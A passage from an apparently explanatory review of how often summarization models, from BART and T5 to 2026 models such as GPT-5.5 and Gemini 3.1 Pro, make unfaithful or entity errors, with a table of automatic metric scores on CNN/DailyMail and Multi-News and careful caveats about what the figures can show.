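The six language models had an average error rate of about 13 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for BART. However, the language models are many times larger, were trained on far more text and can read much longer inputs, and any of these differences could explain the gap. mT5, a multilingual version of T5, did so poorly on both measures that the result probably reflects a failed setup rather than the model's design, which makes it less informative than BART's.

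Automatic scores for smaller models give the opposite result on news. Before applying their sentence-selection method, Wang and colleagues scored summaries by fine-tuned encoder-decoder models and by prompted models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Model | AlignScore | MiniCheck | FaithLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | 91.6 | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 76.0 | 99.1 |
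| CNN/DailyMail | Qwen3.5 9B | 65.2 | 56.8 | 98.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Gemma 4 E4B | 71.3 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| Multi-News | PRIMERA | 53.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Multi-News | Llama 3 8B | 59.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 |
| Multi-News | Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Multi-News | Gemma 4 E4B | 66.4 | 66.8 | 57.9 |

On CNN/DailyMail, BART leads by a wide margin on AlignScore and MiniCheck but is slightly behind Llama and Qwen on FaithLens. BART copies heavily on this dataset, and AlignScore can fall when a summary is paraphrased, so part of BART's lead may come from wording. On Multi-News, no model leads on all three metrics. The human judgements are better evidence about faithfulness, especially for the larger models that people commonly use.

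### Current models, and the missing count of names

For models released in 2026, the available rates of inconsistent summaries come mainly from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that develops hallucination detectors. The leaderboard covers more than 7,700 documents in fields such as law and medicine. CodingFleet, a software vendor that republishes the results, lists rates of 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

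These figures come from an automatic detector, one version of which, HHEM-2.1, had a balanced accuracy of only 55 per cent on Bao and colleagues' hard cases. It should do better on ordinary summaries, but differences of a point or two between models mean little. The leaderboard also does not report errors in names separately.

*LongNovel* treats entity errors as a separate category, in stories of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, but it tests whether models can detect errors in summaries. Its builders inserted many of the errors deliberately and made half of the test summaries faulty, so the benchmark cannot show how often models make such errors on their own. Katwe and colleagues measured entities directly in 2026, but they ran only BART and T5 themselves.

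The closest thing to a comparison of entity hallucination on long documents comes from two separate studies of hospital records. In *SPEER*, 12.6 per cent of the entity mentions in Mistral's unguided summaries had no match in the notes. In the study of rewritten references, LED's rate was 36.8 per cent with the original references and at most 5.6 per cent with the rewritten ones. The records and matching methods differed, so these figures cannot show which design hallucinates less.
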